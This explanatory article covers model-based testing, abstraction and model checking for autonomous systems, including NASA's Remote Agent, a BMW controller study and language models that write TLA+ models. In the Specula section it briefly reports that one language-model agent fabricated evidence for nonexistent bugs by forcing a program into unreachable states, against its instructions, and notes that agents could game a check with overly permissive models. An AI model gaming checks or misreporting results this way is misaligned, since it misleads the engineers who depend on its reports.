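# Model-based testing and model abstraction in the verification of autonomous systems

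## Models, abstraction and model-based testing

In model-based testing, engineers describe the intended behaviour of software or a machine in a model precise enough for a computer to run or search. They then derive tests from the model instead of inventing them by hand. The method is a form of verification, which means establishing whether a system meets its stated requirements. Engineers also verify systems by proving facts about a model or by searching it exhaustively. In all these techniques, the model omits most of what is true of the real machine. Leaving out or merging details is called abstraction, as is the smaller model that results. For spacecraft, drones, robots and self-driving cars, the choice of what to leave out largely determines how useful a verification result is.

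### Autonomous systems and the limits of testing

People give an autonomous system a goal, and the system works out how to achieve it. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) presents the views of a working group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. It lists three characteristics of such systems: they make independent decisions in pursuit of goals, they need little human intervention, and their surroundings are complex and hard to predict. Intelligence is neither required nor sufficient. A clever robot on an assembly line, for example, does not qualify, because the factory controls its surroundings so tightly that engineers can predict every decision it makes.

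Those unpredictable surroundings rule out testing every case, which is impractical even for trivial software. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, give the example of a one-line program that adds two 32-bit integers. It has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at one per nanosecond would take about 585 years. (The chapter rounds the number of inputs up to 10²¹ and so arrives at 30,000 years.) Unlike the adder's output, a robot's next action depends on what has happened to it so far and on distances, speeds and lighting that vary continuously, and a single test may take minutes.

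Repeating a test does not always settle the result either. In *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) reviewed 247 papers on robot testing and identified sensor noise and variation in motors as sources of nondeterminism, which can make the same test pass on one run and fail on another. Collecting enough statistical evidence can also be impractical. Leahy and colleagues consider a requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of motorway driving. One car driving day and night would need 114 years to cover a million hours. A fleet could cover them sooner, but its cars would be on the road before anyone had verified them.

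### States, runs and requirements

Most models used in verification consist of states and transitions. A state gives the values of all the model's variables at one moment, which for a wheeled robot might be its position, heading and speed. A transition is a permitted step from one state to the next, and a run is a sequence of such steps from a starting state. Requirements can then be written as properties of runs. For example, "the robot never hits anything" means that the distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than zero in every state of every run.

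A nondeterministic model allows several next steps from the same state without fixing which will occur. Modellers use nondeterminism where they do not know, or do not want to rely on, what will happen. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) let an obstacle move in any direction at any speed up to a stated maximum, rather than describing how pedestrians or other vehicles behave. Their proofs hold for all of those movements.

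Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a model for a violation of a requirement. In the basic procedure, the tool starts with a list of unexplored states that contains only the initial state. It removes a state from the list, computes every transition that the model permits from that state, and adds any resulting state that it has not found before. It repeats these steps until the list is empty, when it has visited every reachable state. If it finds a forbidden state along the way, it can report the run that led there, which is called a counterexample.

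Testing runs the real machine in the real world, so nobody has to model the physics, but each test covers only one run. Simulation replaces the machine and its surroundings with a computer model. It also covers one run at a time, but it costs far less and avoids damage to robots. Chur and colleagues report that simulators poorly reproduce friction, material deformation and sensor noise, among other things. The resulting difference between simulated and physical behaviour is called the reality gap. Model checking and mathematical proof cover all runs, including those no tester would think to try, but only runs of the model. Mitsch and colleagues note that verification can show that the model contains no violation, but not that the model is realistic. The methods therefore supplement one another. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Formal Specification and Verification of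 Autonomous Robotic Systems* that testing and simulation alone do not provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots.

### Over-approximation, false alarms and missed faults

A proof that a simplified model meets a requirement also holds for the real system if the model is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. Let R be the set of runs that the real system can produce, M the set of runs that the model allows, and B the set of runs that break the requirement. The model is an over-approximation if R ⊆ M. If a tool then shows that no run in M is in B, no run in R is in B either, so the real system meets the requirement. Beyond R ⊆ M, the argument requires no knowledge of the details that the model omits.

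If an abstract model includes every run of the real system plus some extra ones, a requirement that holds for all of the model's runs also holds for the system. The same inference fails for a claim such as "there is some way for the robot to reach the door", since the run that reaches the door may be one of the extra runs.

The extra runs in M can cause false alarms, because the tool may find a run that is in both M and B but that the real system cannot produce. Merging states easily leads to this. Suppose a model divides a floor into square cells and allows a step from one cell to another whenever the robot could make that step from some point in the first cell. From the right-hand edge of cell 1 the robot can reach the left-hand edge of cell 2, and from the right-hand edge of cell 2 it can reach cell 3. The model therefore contains a two-step run from cell 1 to cell 3, but no robot could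 follow it without jumping across cell 2 between the two steps. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, call this a spurious counterexample. Their tool removes it by automatically splitting the merged state that caused it.

Suppose that the model omits something the real system can do, so that R is not contained in M. A proof that M avoids B is still mathematically correct, but it doesn't cover the real runs outside M, so any fault in those runs is missed. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a cruise control that receives four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. An unrestricted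 model of the surroundings allows all 16 combinations each time the software reads its inputs. The seemingly reasonable assumption that nobody presses both pedals at once cuts these to 12. The model checker then never tries the combinations with both pedals down, so if the software crashes on them, the proof still succeeds and a driver who presses both pedals can cause the crash.

To address this, they keep the assumption but check it at runtime with a monitor, a small program that runs alongside the real system and reports any input the model excludes. They generate the monitor from the same description of the surroundings that restricts the model checker. Mitsch and colleagues do something similar for their robots, but a mismatch also triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping.

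Engineers sometimes deliberately leave behaviour out of a model, producing an under-approximation. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) cites bounded model checking, which examines runs only up to a fixed length. Any violation found in such a model is real if the model is otherwise accurate, but finding none does not rule out violations in longer runs. Ordinary testing can also miss violations. Pezzè and Young call this optimistic inaccuracy, and they call the tendency to reject correct systems pessimistic inaccuracy. They argue that pessimistic inaccuracy is not always preferable, even for dangerous systems, because a person can pick the real faults out of a few spurious reports but cannot cope with a long list made up mostly of false alarms.

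### A robot that has to stop in time

A small calculation shows both errors. A robot drives at v = 1 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its sensor detects the obstacle at some fixed range, the robot carries on at the same speed for a delay ε, and then it brakes at a rate b. It covers εv during the delay. Braking takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/2b. The stopping distance is therefore

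d = εv + v²/2b.

This is the rule that Mitsch and colleagues prove safe for stationary obstacles, in the special case of a robot that does not speed up during the delay. (Their general rule allows for that. A robot at 1 m/s that can both accelerate and brake at 1 m/s², with a delay of up to 0.05 s, needs 0.61 m.)

Suppose the delay is at most 0.1 s and the brakes deliver between 0.8 and 1.0 m/s², depending on wear and on the floor. The worst-case stopping distance is 0.1 + 1/1.6 = 0.725 m, so a sensor range of 0.6 m is too short and 0.8 m is enough. Two engineers without these figures might model the robot as follows.

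| | Delay | Braking | Longest stopping distance | 0.6 m sensor | 0.8 m sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | up to 0.1 s | 0.8 to 1.0 m/s² | 0.725 m | unsafe | safe |
| Narrow model | none | 1.0 m/s² | 0.5 m | passes: missed fault | passes |
| Loose model | up to 0.3 s | 0.5 to 1.0 m/s² | 1.3 m | fails | fails: false alarm |

The narrow model omits the delay and the weaker braking, so it excludes exactly the runs that end in a collision. It also passes the longer sensor, which is in fact adequate, but the proof does not establish this for the real robot. The loose model is an over-approximation, so any sensor it passes is safe, including one with a range of 1.4 m. However, it rejects every sensor with a range between 0.725 m and 1.3 m, although all of them are adequate. Measuring the robot a little more accurately would avoid many of these rejections. A model with a delay of up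 to 0.12 s and braking of at least 0.75 m/s² still covers the real robot's behaviour, but it requires a range of only 0.787 m and so passes the 0.8 m sensor.

Testing alone could easily have missed the fault. With new brakes that deliver the full 1.0 m/s², the robot stops within 0.6 m however late it reacts. A new robot with the short sensor would complete an afternoon of trials without a collision, and the failures would begin some months later.

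Every model here also assumes that the obstacle stands still, and refining the braking figures would not reveal the effect of that assumption. If a person may walk towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot needs 2.075 m to guarantee that it stops before any contact, according to the rule that Mitsch and colleagues prove for moving obstacles.

### Model-based testing, step by step

The model in the braking calculation describes what the robot can do, whereas model-based testing usually starts from a reference model of what the robot should do and compares the real machine with it. *One Evaluation of Model-Based Testing and its Automation* (Pretschner, Prenninger and colleagues, 2005) sets out the general procedure. For the same robot, it works as follows.

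1. Build the model. Four states may be enough: driving, obstacle in range, braking, stopped. The expected result is a stop within 0.725 m of the point where the obstacle came into range. The model says nothing about the floor, the battery or what the obstacle is made of. This step often pays for itself, since writing an exact model exposes gaps and contradictions in the written requirements.
2. Select runs. A model with a loop in it has endlessly many runs, so the engineer needs a rule for choosing some. The rule might be to use every transition at least once, to draw runs at random with given probabilities, or to exercise one particular function. A model checker can do the choosing. Given the false requirement "the robot never brakes from full speed", it returns a run in which the robot does just that, and the run becomes a test.
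3. Concretise the inputs. "Obstacle in range" is not something anyone can do to a robot. Somebody has to turn it into a cardboard box, 0.8 m in front of the bumper, on a vinyl floor, with the battery half charged. These details come from the engineer or from a program written for the purpose.
4. Execute the test on the system under test, the real robot, and record the readings from its wheels and range sensor.
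5. Abstract the outputs. The recording may hold thousands of numbers. The model knows only "stopped" and a distance, so a program reduces the recording to those terms.
6. Compare the result with what the model expects, and report any difference.

Tests can miss faults because of choices made at steps 3 and 5, as well as because of the model itself. If the engineer always chooses vinyl, the robot is never tested on carpet. If step 5 records only whether the robot touched the box, a stop at 0.79 m looks the same as a stop at 0.6 m. Pretschner and colleagues mention an extreme case in which the comparison registers only whether the software raised an error, which they say is sometimes enough. They also explain that the reference model has to be simpler than the system because somebody must check it against what people actually want, and checking a model that held every detail of the system would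 take as much work as checking the system directly. But tests derived from a model cannot examine anything the model leaves out.

A reference model can also be too narrow or too loose, but the consequences are reversed. If the narrow model is the reference, with its stopping distance of exactly 0.5 m, a healthy robot that stops at 0.65 m fails the test, which is a false alarm. With the loose model, which allows 1.3 m, a robot whose brakes have worn down to 0.6 m/s² stops within 0.93 m and passes, so the fault is missed. A model loose enough to be safe in a proof may therefore be far too loose for judging a test. How closely the system must agree with the reference model is a question of conformance, which researchers have defined exactly in several ways.

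The procedure as described suits a system that responds to the same inputs in the same way. *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which several rovers fetch items from dangerous terrain. The command centre sends out more rovers than there are items, because it expects some to get stuck or break down, and assigns the items as rovers arrive. Testers therefore cannot specify in advance which rover should receive which command. Instead, the tool tests online, working out each step from what the rovers have done so far. The paper also replaces the single reference model, which would have to describe correct behaviour in all operational situations, with a library of smaller scenarios, each covering one aspect of the mission. A separate check must establish that the library omits nothing important.

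### State-space explosion

A model can't include every detail to avoid the problems that omissions cause, because the number of states grows too quickly. A 10 m by 10 m floor divided into 10 cm cells gives a robot 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible positions. With 8 headings and 10 speeds, the model has 800,000 states. With 1 mm cells, 360 headings and 1,000 speeds, the same robot on the same empty floor has 10⁸ positions and 3.6 × 10¹³ states, 45 million times as many. Each new variable multiplies the total by the number of values it can take, and this growth is known as state-space explosion. Adding a second robot squares the count, so even on the coarse grid two robots have 6.4 × 10¹¹ joint states.

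*A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (2026), an account of a Dutch model-checking toolset, reports that the first realistic model its developers tried had 74 states and took many hours. Today the tools can generate more than 100,000 states per second, depending on the model, and can handle about 10¹⁰ states when they store each one separately. At 100,000 states per second, the coarse grid takes 8 seconds and the fine grid takes more than 11 years. The fine grid also has 3,600 times as many states as the tools can store this way. *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (2025) reports that graphics processors have sped up this kind of search by factors of hundreds. A factor of 300 would reduce the 11 years to two weeks, but there would still be too many states to store.

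Symbolic methods can handle larger models because they store whole sets of states as compact logical formulas instead of listing them one by one. Clarke and colleagues cite hardware designs with more than 10¹²⁰ states that have been checked this way. Whether a tool can handle a model therefore depends heavily on the model's regularity, not just its number of states. Clarke and colleagues still regard state explosion as a major hurdle for large industrial designs.

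The alternative is to choose the level of detail to suit the requirement. For the robot with the 0.8 m sensor, suppose that rounding its position to a cell adds one cell's length to the stopping distance that a safe model must assume. With 10 cm cells, the 0.725 m becomes 0.825 m, which exceeds the sensor's range, so the model raises a false alarm. Millimetre cells would remove the alarm, but even with 8 headings and 10 speeds they give 8 × 10⁹ states, which would take about 22 hours to explore at 100,000 states per second and is close to the most that the tools can store. Cells of 5 cm give 0.775 m, which is within the sensor's range, and with the same headings and speeds the model has 3.2 million states, which take about half a minute to explore.

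## NASA's Remote Agent spacecraft controller

In the spring of 1997, engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center modelled part of the Remote Agent, a program built to control a spacecraft without step-by-step commands from Earth. They had to decide how much detail to keep in the model, which they then searched for faults. They found five. Two years later, the Remote Agent took control of the space probe Deep Space 1 and got stuck within a day, because another part of the program contained a fault of the same form as one of those five. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes both episodes.

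### From 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model

The Remote Agent had three parts. The Planner and Scheduler turned a mission goal, such as photographing an asteroid, into a plan of tasks. The Executive carried out the plan by commanding the spacecraft's systems. Livingstone diagnosed failures by comparing the spacecraft's observed state with its expected state, and suggested remedies to the Executive.

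The Ames group modelled only the core services of the Executive, which ran many tasks at once and kept them from interfering with each other. One task might need a camera on while another needed it off, so a task had to lock a property such as "camera on" in a table before making it true. A separate database recorded what was currently true on the spacecraft. If the camera then failed, the table and the database no longer matched, and the tasks that depended on the camera had to stop. A background program called a daemon was responsible for stopping them. It waited until the table or the database changed, then compared the two.

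The program was about 3,000 lines of Lisp. The group rewrote it by hand as 500 lines of Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN. A Promela model consists of concurrent processes that share variables, and SPIN searches the orders in which their steps can interleave. The model kept the operations on the lock table and dropped most other details. It also had only a few tasks and properties, to limit state-space explosion.

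Nobody proved that these simplifications preserved the program's errors. The model had fewer tasks than the real Executive, so it was not an over-approximation, and Havelund and colleagues accept that they may have missed some errors. However, every error they found in the model was also in the Lisp code.

Building the model took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, and checking it took about one week. Very little of that was computer time. Versions of the model typically had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and SPIN searched each in 20 seconds or less, using at most 7 MB of memory.

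### The five errors

The group checked two requirements, which they chose only after they had built the model. The release requirement was that a task gives up all its locks before it ends. The abort requirement was that if the database contradicts an entry in the lock table, every task relying on that lock terminates. Attempting to verify them exposed five errors:

- The daemon could interrupt a task that was just about to release a lock, and the task then ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the surrounding code against such an interruption, but not the release itself.
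- The daemon could miss a change and go to sleep, so that the tasks affected by the change never stopped.
- Two other pieces of code also violated the abort requirement. The paper gives no details of them.
- One piece of code ran twice instead of once, which wasted time but did no harm.

The daemon missed changes because of a race condition, an error that appears only when concurrent steps happen in a particular order. The programmers had foreseen that something might change while the daemon was busy, so they gave each kind of event a counter that went up whenever the event occurred. The daemon was supposed to sleep only if the counters had not changed since its last round.

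1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds no disagreement.
2. It reads the counters. They still add up to 5, so its next step will be to go to sleep.
3. Before it takes that step, another process gets a turn. The camera fails, the database changes, and the counters go up to 6. The change also sends a wake-up signal, but this has no effect because the daemon is still awake.
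4. The daemon gets its turn back and goes to sleep. It has already read the counters and does not read them again.

The camera is now off, and the tasks that need it keep running until a later event wakes the daemon. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the test and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that no other process can interrupt.

The Remote Agent's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise. Testing is weak at finding such errors because, as Pecheur explains in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, testers choose the inputs but not the order in which concurrent processes run. A model checker controls that order and can go back to try the alternatives.

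### Testing on the ground and failure in flight

The 1997 analysis was a feasibility study, and the Remote Agent qualified for flight mainly through conventional testing. Engineers tested the expected mission scenario and variations on it, using testbeds that reproduced the spacecraft with different degrees of fidelity. They ran a wide range of variations on the low-fidelity testbeds, which were fast and readily available, and found and fixed between 100 and 200 bugs in 18 months. They ran some of the most likely variations on the medium-fidelity testbeds. The high-fidelity testbeds were in heavy demand and hard to configure, and one run could take hours or days, so the engineers used them only for the expected scenarios and some checks of timing and performance. Two final rehearsals with mission control revealed only minor problems.

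Most of the known bugs were therefore found on the lowest-fidelity testbeds. Those testbeds also ran far more varied tests, so this doesn't show that low fidelity makes any particular fault easier to expose. Separating the effect of fidelity from that of test variety would require running the same tests, with the same deliberately planted faults, on every testbed.

At 11:04 on the morning of 17 May 1999, almost seven months after Deep Space 1 was launched, a signal confirmed that the Remote Agent was in control of the spacecraft. It had achieved 70% of its objectives by 7:00 the next morning, when the ground team realised that it had failed to carry out a command. The Executive was stuck, although the spacecraft and the rest of the Remote Agent were healthy. The team found the cause by late afternoon, and that Friday the Remote Agent achieved the remaining 30% in a new six-hour scenario.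 The team had also written a patch, but the mission's managers chose not to send it because they considered it insufficiently tested and the fault very unlikely to recur.

The fault involved two tasks in the Executive that took turns waking each other. The first task checked a counter to see whether event 1 had occurred since its last round. If not, it waited for event 1, and then it sent event 2 to the second task. In flight, event 1 arrived between the check and the wait, so the first task waited for another event 1. The second task would send one only after receiving event 2 from the first, so the two tasks were in deadlock, each waiting for the other.

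This was the same error as the daemon's, a missing critical section around a test and a wait, but its result was worse. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's flight system testbed had not produced the timing that triggers it. Modelling the whole Executive in 1997 would not have caught it either, because the programmers wrote the faulty code after that analysis ended. To catch it, someone would have had to repeat the analysis on the new code or search that code for the known error pattern.

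### The weekend experiment and Java PathFinder

The Ames group wanted to know whether their tools could have found the flight error. On the Friday after the failure, they obtained the Executive's source code without being told where the error was. One team read the code and passed about 700 suspicious lines to a second team without revealing what they suspected. By Sunday morning the second team had a model, and the model checker reported the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

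The experiment was less blind than this suggests. Both teams knew that the failure involved communication between a Planner process and an Executive process, and members of both recognised the pattern from 1997. Once they had isolated the relevant code, extracting the model took about two hours. The result is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about a small piece of code, but weaker evidence that the tools would have led anyone to the right 700 lines.

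The second team wrote their model in Java and used Java PathFinder, which translates a large subset of Java into Promela so that SPIN can check it. The group had developed the tool after 1997 to avoid another long translation by hand, but it did not work on Lisp, the Executive's language, so they still had to translate that code by hand.

Translation was easier for Livingstone, whose engineers had already described the spacecraft as components with modes such as "on", "off" and "broken". Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan's *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems* presents a program that converts such descriptions for SMV, a symbolic model checker. The program converted the full Deep Space 1 description, several thousand lines long, and the checks revealed several minor bugs that extensive testing had missed. Descriptions of two mobile robots, which had undergone much less testing,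 contained significant bugs, including modes that the robot could never enter. The checks cover the consistency of a description but not the physical surroundings or the software that reasons from it, so a description could pass them all and still lead to a wrong diagnosis.

Even with a translator, someone has to simplify the program. The event counters in the Lisp code could grow without limit, giving the program infinitely many states, so the second team made theirs count 0, 1, 2 and return to 0. They did not prove that this was safe, and in general it isn't. If three events arrive between two checks, the model's counter is back at its old value and the task goes to sleep, whereas the real task would detect a change and continue. The model could therefore raise a false alarm or miss a fault. The simplification did no harm here because a single badly timed event is enough to cause the deadlock.

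### Predicate abstraction and counterexample-guided refinement

The group's next tool avoided this problem by simplifying Java programs with predicate abstraction, which replaces variables with true-or-false statements about them, called predicates. The task in the deadlock only checks whether the counter still equals the value it saved last time, so the engineer can have the tool replace both numbers with the predicate "equal".

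The tool then rewrites every instruction that affects the predicate. Where the original program adds 1 to the counter, the new program makes "equal" false if it was true. If "equal" was already false, the new program allows it to become true or stay false, because the noted value might have been exactly one more than the counter. An automatic prover works out these cases, and the resulting program is an over-approximation of the original.

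The engineer still has to choose the predicates, and a poor choice gives a model too rough to prove anything useful. Counterexample-guided refinement, the method that Clarke and colleagues automated, uses the false alarms to improve the model. Applied to predicates, it is a loop:

1. Check the abstract model. If no run violates the requirement, the real program meets it too, and the work is done.
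2. Otherwise, replay the counterexample with the program's original variables. If every step is possible, the fault is real.
3. If some step is impossible, the counterexample is spurious. Refine the model by adding a predicate that excludes the step, and return to the first stage.

Suppose the requirement is that the task never goes to sleep when an event has arrived since it last noted the counter, and the abstraction starts with "equal" as its only predicate. For the program as flown, the model checker finds a run in which the test succeeds, an event arrives and the task goes to sleep. With actual values, the task has noted 5 and the counter is at 5, so the test succeeds. The counter then goes up to 6, and the task goes to sleep. Every step is possible in the program, so the fault is real.

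With the test and the wait in a critical section, the model checker finds a different run, in which two events arrive while the task is busy.

| | Real counter | Noted value | "Equal" in the first model | "Equal" after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | true | true |
| After the first event | 6 | 5 | false | false |
| After the second event | 7 | 5 | true or false | false |

In the first model, the second event can make "equal" true again, and the task goes to sleep with two events waiting. In the replay, the task compares 7 with 5 and stays awake, so the counterexample is spurious. Adding the predicate "the counter is at least as large as the noted value" excludes it. This predicate is true at the start, because the task copies its noted value from the counter, and it stays true as the counter rises. When it holds, adding 1 makes the counter strictly larger than the noted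 value, so "equal" must become false. The next check finds no violation. The model now uses two true-or-false values in place of two unlimited numbers, and the proof holds however high the counter goes.

The loop can take longer, and for a program with unlimited data it may never end, because each new predicate can leave another spurious run to exclude.

### Models written by language models

Pecheur considered turning a program into a model the most time-consuming part of checking software, and expected the simplification to be harder to automate than the translation. Engineers can now ask a language model to do both. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 papers on this and related uses, including seven in which a language model wrote formal models for a model checker. Across the papers, language models generally got the syntax right but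 had trouble with the meaning.

Most of the measurements use TLA+, a language for describing states and transitions, and its model checker TLC. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight language models 400 short Python functions to model. The best of them, DeepSeek-V3 from late 2024, wrote a model that TLC could check without failures for 66% of the functions, within three attempts. On average, its models contained only about half of the states in reference models that people had corrected by hand. Rewriting the Python beforehand as an explicit series of states and jumps raised that share to 69%, but lowered the proportion of functions with a checkable model to 56%. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tested language models on written descriptions instead of code. The strongest was correct 16% of the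 time, or 26% when it also received the names it was supposed to use.

The Executive has little in common with short functions, because its errors came from several tasks running at once. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could write TLA+ models of real concurrent software. It recorded the steps of the running program and scored each TLA+ model by the share of step types it could reproduce without a mismatch. Several language models from mid-2025 scored 100% on a simple 213-line lock, but the best score was 15% on Etcd Raft, which uses 2,159 lines of code to keep copies of data consistent across several computers. The researchers had also done part of the simplification by listing in each task what the TLA+ model had to include and what it should leave out.

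The newest results are much better. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) built *Specula*, a system in which language-model agents read a program and its documentation, infer the requirements, and write TLA+ models with no human help. The agents use the requirements to decide what to leave out. For example, one requirement for a concurrent hash map, a type of data structure, was that no entry gets lost, so the agents modelled how the program marks and stores each entry but omitted the formula that decides where an entry goes.

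Specula then checks and repairs its models in a loop much like counterexample-guided refinement. It runs the real program and tests whether the model can reproduce the recorded steps. An agent could pass that test by writing a model that allows almost anything, so Specula also uses TLC to look for violations of the requirements. When TLC finds one, the agents try to trigger it in the real program. If they can't, they use the failure to correct the model or the requirement. About 48% of the violations that reached this stage were real bugs, and about 49% were errors in the model or the requirements. Specula had to repair its first model for each of the 48 systems it checked.

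It found 249 bugs in those systems, 207 of them new. One, at least five years old, was a deadlock in libgomp, a library that coordinates parallel threads in programs compiled with GCC. A thread could wake up, fail to detect the work waiting for it and go back to sleep, much as the Remote Agent's tasks did.

Checking a system with Specula took a median of 3.7 hours and cost $57, compared with the 12 person-weeks that the Ames group spent on their model alone. The programs ranged from 2,000 to 95,000 lines, so the Executive's core services would have been among the smaller ones. But none of the programs controlled a spacecraft or a robot. Specula also does not guarantee that its models contain all the relevant behaviour. If the agents omit behaviour that no recorded run contains, the search can miss a fault, as the Ames group's search could.

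A comparison on five of the systems, with every agent using the same language model, Claude Opus 4.8, shows how much the simplification matters. An agent with the standard TLA+ tools scored 82% on the SysMoBench measures of model quality, compared with 100% for Specula, but it found only 3 bugs while Specula found 62. The first agent's models mostly ran and matched the code, but often left out the behaviour in which the bugs occurred.

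The results also depend on the language model. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found 10 of the 62 bugs, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 it found none. Sonnet also produced false alarms, and in six cases it made a nonexistent bug appear real by forcing the running program into a state it could not have reached on its own. The instructions prohibited this, and Opus did not do it.

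## Testing an automotive controller against a reference model

The Ames group searched a model for faults, whereas model-based testing runs the program itself. In a 2005 study with the carmaker BMW, Pretschner and colleagues measured what a model adds to testing. They tested the controller of a car's infotainment network, which connects devices such as the CD changer and the navigation system. The controller follows fixed rules and is not autonomous. The study matters because few others have compared tests made with and without a model on the same software by counting the real errors each set found.

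### Five kinds of abstraction

The controller, called the NetworkMaster, keeps a registry of the functions available on the network and their addresses. Other devices request these addresses from it, and it must update the registry when a device joins or drops out. The model had 16 named states and 104 transitions, and corresponded to about 12,300 lines of C code.

Pretschner and colleagues simplified the controller in five ways. The table's last column gives an example of a fault that tests from such a model could miss.

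| Abstraction | What the model left out or merged | Possible missed fault |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The controller's periodic check that every device is still alive | The controller never makes the check |
| Data | Error codes that the controller should treat alike became one value | The program mishandles one of those codes |
| Communication | Consecutive signals in the same transaction became one signal | The program sends them in the wrong order |
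| Temporal | A timer became two events, "started" and "expired" | The timeout is slightly too short |
| Structural | The devices became entries in one data structure instead of separate components | The program fails only with some detail of a real device |

A translation program filled in the missing details so that the abstract tests could run on a real network. For a group of error codes, it picked one code arbitrarily. For "expired", it inserted a wait of the timer's actual length.

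All five simplifications lose information. A modeller can also shorten a model without losing any, for example by calling a library function instead of writing out its steps, but a model shortened only this way would be as hard to check as the program.

### Seven test suites and 26 errors

The researchers built the model from BMW's existing requirements, which were informal diagrams of messages passing between devices. Building it exposed 3 major inconsistencies, 7 omissions and 20 ambiguities in the requirements. The researchers then corrected the diagrams. An outside company, which did not receive the model, used the corrected diagrams to write a software simulation of the controller, and this simulation became the system under test.

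They then ran seven test suites. Three were written by hand without the model: 43 tests from the original diagrams, 50 from the corrected ones, and 61 that test engineers wrote in their usual way. The other four were as follows.

| How the tests were made | Tests | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, while stepping through the model | 105 | 18 |
| Generated from the model for 33 stated purposes | 990 | 23 |
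| Generated from the model at random | 600 | 15 |
| Random inputs chosen without the model | 450 | 8 |

A stated purpose might be to see how the controller reacts when a device does not respond. Without such purposes, the generator produced more than half as many tests, but they found far fewer errors. The three handwritten suites found roughly as many errors as the 600 random tests from the model.

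The suites revealed 26 errors, and no suite found them all. Thirteen were programming errors. Eleven were requirements errors, which had to be fixed by changing the requirements documents. The other two were in the model, because the modellers had misunderstood the requirements. Suites based on the model found two to six times as many requirements errors as the others, but about the same number of programming errors. The gain therefore came largely from having to read the requirements carefully to build the model.

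Automation helped less than the table suggests. The 105 handmade tests and those from the corrected diagrams, 148 in all, found 20 errors. The generated suite found three more but used more than six times as many tests. It found five errors that the other tests missed and missed two that they found, bringing the combined total to 25. The five errors that only the generated tests found arose in situations so odd that the researchers doubted a human tester would have thought of them. Experts on the system considered those situations unlikely.

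Each of the 990 tests took at least 10 seconds to run, or just under three hours in total. The greater burden was examining the failed runs by hand to work out which had the same cause.

The expected outputs came from the model in all seven suites, even those whose inputs people had chosen without it. The study therefore measured how well a model helps engineers choose inputs. Testers with no model would have had to work out the correct outputs from incomplete documents, and might have accepted some wrong ones. However, the suites came from different people with different knowledge of the controller, the software was an early version, and the researchers did not measure cost.

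### Why coverage stopped at 75%

The researchers also measured what share of the program's conditions, and of the decisions that depend on them, the tests had made both true and false. No suite exceeded 75% coverage, although the researchers had already excluded most of the C functions that had no counterpart in the model.

The model also omitted some behaviour of the functions it did represent. For instance, code for timing was scattered through these functions, but the model contained no physical time, so nothing in it led the test generator to exercise the timing conditions. Coverage of the model itself stopped at 79% because the code generated from it to measure coverage contained conditions that were always true.

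The number of errors a test suite found correlated more strongly with its coverage of the model (0.84) than with its coverage of the program (0.68). But the random inputs chosen without the model found only eight errors, even though they covered a comparatively large part of the program. Among the suites with the highest coverage, a further increase often revealed no new errors. Coverage is therefore a poor substitute for counting the errors a suite finds.

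### Later comparisons

Twenty years later, studies of the method's effects in industry were still limited and their results unclear, especially over the long term, according to Cao et al. in *A Mixed Methods Study of Model Based GUI Testing in Real World* (2025). They ran controlled experiments, surveys and interviews with an industrial partner, and found that effectiveness and ease of maintenance differed between immediate and extended use. In an earlier comparison, *Assessing model-based testing* (2014), one tester at a software company tested a web system manually while another at a research centre used a model. With one person per method, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the tester.

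The newest comparisons are between test generators. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models for Automated Model-Based Test* (Sanli, Kilincceker and Cetinkaya, 2026) tested five language models from 2025 on covering every transition in four state machines, the largest with 259 transitions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, covered 96.3% of the transitions on average, with suites averaging 300 steps. GraphWalker, a widely used test generator, covered all of them in 524 steps with its quicker random method.

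This is weaker evidence for language models than it looks. Ordinary graph algorithms can compute a shortest tour of all the transitions, so a random walk is a weak baseline. For a banking website, only 46 of Claude's 225 tests passed, yet the suite scored 100% coverage. When a test contained a step the state machine did not allow, the evaluation restarted from a known state and still counted the valid parts. The study did not measure how many faults the tests found.

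### Input-output conformance

Counting errors does not tell an engineer when to stop testing. To ask whether a set of tests can prove that a system agrees with its model, one first needs an exact definition of agreement. A common one is input-output conformance, or ioco, which the computer scientist Jan Tretmans introduced in the 1990s. A system conforms if, after any run that the model specifies, it gives only outputs that the model allows at that point. In symbols, a system I conforms to a model S if

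out(I after σ) ⊆ out(S after σ) for every run σ of S,

where "out" is the set of outputs that can come next.

Suppose a device asks the NetworkMaster for the CD player's address, and the model allows two replies, the address or "not registered". A controller that always gives the address conforms, because it need not produce every reply the model allows, but one that replies "busy" does not. If a device sends a request that the model does not include, any reaction conforms.

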